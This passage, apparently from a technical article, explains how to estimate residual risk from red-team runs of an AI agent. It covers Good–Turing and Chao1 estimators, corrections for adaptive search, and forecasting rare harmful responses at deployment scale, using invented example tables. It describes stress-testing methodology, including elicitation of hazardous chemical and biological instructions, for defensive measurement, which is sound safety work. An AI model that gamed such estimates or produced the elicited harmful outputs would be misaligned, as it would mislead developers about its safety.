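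Every simulated user meets exactly one defect, so n is the same whether it counts users or defect reports. In practice, the two counts can differ. Suppose 2,000 customers try the refund agent, 100 of them meet a defect, and 12 defects each affect only one customer. Dividing 12 by the 100 reports gives a 12% chance that the next report describes a new defect. Dividing 12 by all 2,000 customers gives a 0.6% chance that the next customer meets a new defect.

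Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also argue that defects hidden behind other defects need no separate treatment, because they can't affect more users than the defect in front of them. This holds only until the developer fixes the defect in front. If a bug stops 30% of customers at the identity check, fixing it could send all of them into code that nobody has tested. The paper describes the estimate as a snapshot of the current version, so the team needs new reports after the fix.

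### What counts as a species

A tester can get almost any answer by changing the definition of a species. The table shows invented but consistent results for the same 500 runs of the refund agent:

| Species | Distinct | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance of a new one | Share seen (Chao1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final declared state | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Set of tools used | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0.4% | 86% |
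| Sequence of tools | 40 | 15 | 5 | 3% | 64% |
| Sequence of tools with their arguments | 310 | 240 | 40 | 48% | 30% |
| Full text of the trace | 500 | 500 | 0 | 100% | 0.4% |

The top row would reassure a developer and the bottom row would suggest that testing had barely begun, but neither is very useful. The tester has to choose an abstraction, as when defining states, and the statistics can't determine which one to use.

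The estimate can also go wrong when one run contains several species. If a species is a single line of code, the first run of a program might reach 23 new lines, and Good–Turing would then put the chance of something new at 2,300%. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, fix this by counting the runs that contain at least one singleton instead of the singletons themselves. For example, suppose that in 500 runs of an agent, 40 transitions between tools each occur in only one run, and all 40 come from the same eight runs. Counting runs instead of singletons lowers the estimate from 40/500, or 8%, to 8/500, or 1.6%.

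The correction can save hours of testing. On the database program SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell below one in 1,000 after about six minutes of random testing. The corrected estimate fell below that level after seven minutes, whereas the ordinary one took nearly six hours. The chance of new code is still a very loose upper limit on the chance of a new bug. On four programs with known crashes, even the corrected estimate was on average roughly 40 to 350 times too high as an estimate of the chance of a new bug.

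Testers also choose what counts as one sample. Fuzzing researchers often group all the inputs from a 15-minute period. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes repeating the calculation with other periods, such as an hour. A reliable estimate of the total should stay about the same. A red team could do this with little extra work by grouping its runs in tens and recalculating.

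### When the search learns from its results

Red-team runs often break the assumption that tests are independent draws from a fixed distribution. One cause is memory left over from earlier tests, for which Böhme recommends a full reset before each test, as the W-method also requires.

Adaptive search is harder to correct for because it learns from earlier attacks, which keeps changing the distribution. If the search follows each new tool sequence with two variants of the same attack, and both repeat the sequence, there will soon be no singletons (sequences seen exactly once). The estimate then falls to zero, however much remains undiscovered.

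Böhme's original experiments ran AFL, a fuzzer that learns from its results, on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, and the estimates were reasonably accurate. But Böhme and Liyanage later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), that the ordinary estimators systematically and substantially underestimate risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the permitted risk.

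Researchers have since tried several corrections. The Reset estimator counts singletons only from the most recent part of the search, after the fuzzer last added an input to its collection of starting points. The Mean Local estimator keeps a separate count for each starting point and averages the results, giving more weight to those the fuzzer is more likely to choose. Lee and Böhme compared these on eight programs, along with a version of Mean Local that counts runs containing singletons:

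| Estimator | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Reset | about 2,600 times too low |
| Mean Local | about 70 times too high |
| Mean Local, counting runs with singletons | about 33 times too high |

For a safety decision, overestimating risk is much better than underestimating it, but a 33-fold overestimate would turn a real risk of 0.1% into an estimate of 3.3%. The best version overestimated by a factor of only about two on SQLite, but by a factor of several hundred on two other programs.

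In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues predict how fast a search will reach new code. They shuffle the order within stretches of the search record so that each stretch resembles a sample from a fixed distribution. They then estimate the discovery rate for each stretch and extend the trend. On four of five programs, the error was at least ten times smaller than with the standard method.

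It may also help to wait until the number of singletons has fallen to the number of species seen twice. Some researchers think the effect of learning is small by then, and Attanayake and colleagues have published a plan to test this. The example above, with 15 singletons and five sequences seen twice, hasn't reached that point.

A red team can avoid most of these corrections by separating the search from the estimate. After the adaptive search, the team can freeze the program that writes the attacks, turn off its feedback, and draw 500 new attacks for the estimate. The extra runs cost money but make the estimate much more trustworthy.

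Even this number applies only to attacks from the team's own generator. A real attacker draws from a different distribution, so a tool sequence that appears once in 750 of the team's runs might appear in every one of the attacker's. Estimates based on ordinary customers' reports have the same limitation.

### Forecasting failures at a larger scale

A developer may test a model on 1,000 queries and then release it to receive many more. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates what might happen at the larger scale from each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour. This gives more information than recording only whether the query worked, because an attack that fails in a single trial may still have a 1% chance of working.

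The method has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare it is among the test queries.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

The line often rises quickly. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves the exponent of the highest expected probability:

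| Queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴, or 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10⁻², or 1% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹, or 10% |
| 100,000 | 10^−0.5, or 32% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each might see no failures and still be able to forecast that, among 100,000 queries, one would cause a failure about a third of the times it was run.

The main experiments used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to predict 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method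 that modelled all the probabilities, not just the highest, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the highest probability in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the main method.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate from the model's word probabilities. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies and searched them for keywords. Their forecasts of when the highest probability would exceed 50% were right 75% of the time.

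The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who don't adapt and tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, suggest that the pattern may reflect the mix of prompts in the dataset more than the model's behaviour. If so, a forecast from one attack generator might not hold for another, even with the same model.

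Using the method on agents would also be expensive. Measuring 1,000 attacks with 100 full runs each takes 100,000 runs, or about $3,000 at three cents per run. Even then, 100 runs per attack are too few to distinguish a probability of 0.01% from zero. Pernice and Aranguri reduce the number of runs by blending the model with a less safe version of itself, in which rare failures are more common. They estimated rare harmful behaviour in a small Qwen model with a thirtieth of the usual number of runs. A developer is more likely than an outside tester to have a less safe version of the model.

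### What a developer can claim

Suppose the refund agent's developer has covered every transition in the table and has also drawn 500 independent attacks from a frozen generator. The two results support different claims:

| | Coverage score | Residual-risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "The suite exercised all 24 transitions in our table." | "About 3% of further runs like these would show a new tool sequence." |
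| What it requires | A list of obligations and a witness rule | Independent runs from one fixed source |
| What it shows about gaps | Which listed items are missing | How often something new would appear, but not what |
| Effect of an adaptive search | None, if the traces contain the witnesses | Often makes the estimate too low |

A developer can improve a coverage score or a Good–Turing estimate without making the agent safer. A short list of obligations is easy to cover, and a narrow attack generator soon stops producing anything new. For example, if the team sent the same polite greeting 500 times and the agent always called the same tool, the Good–Turing estimate would be zero. An estimate therefore needs a description of the attack generator and the definition of a species, just as a coverage score needs its list of obligations.

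A team can learn more by making a separate estimate for each declared state. Suppose 450 of the 500 attacks arrive before a refund is approved and produce three of the singletons, while the other 50 arrive after approval and produce 12. The overall estimate is still 3%, but the separate estimates are 0.7% before approval and 24% after. Transition coverage would be the same whether the team had tried one attack after approval or 50, but the separate estimates show that the next runs should target the state after approval.
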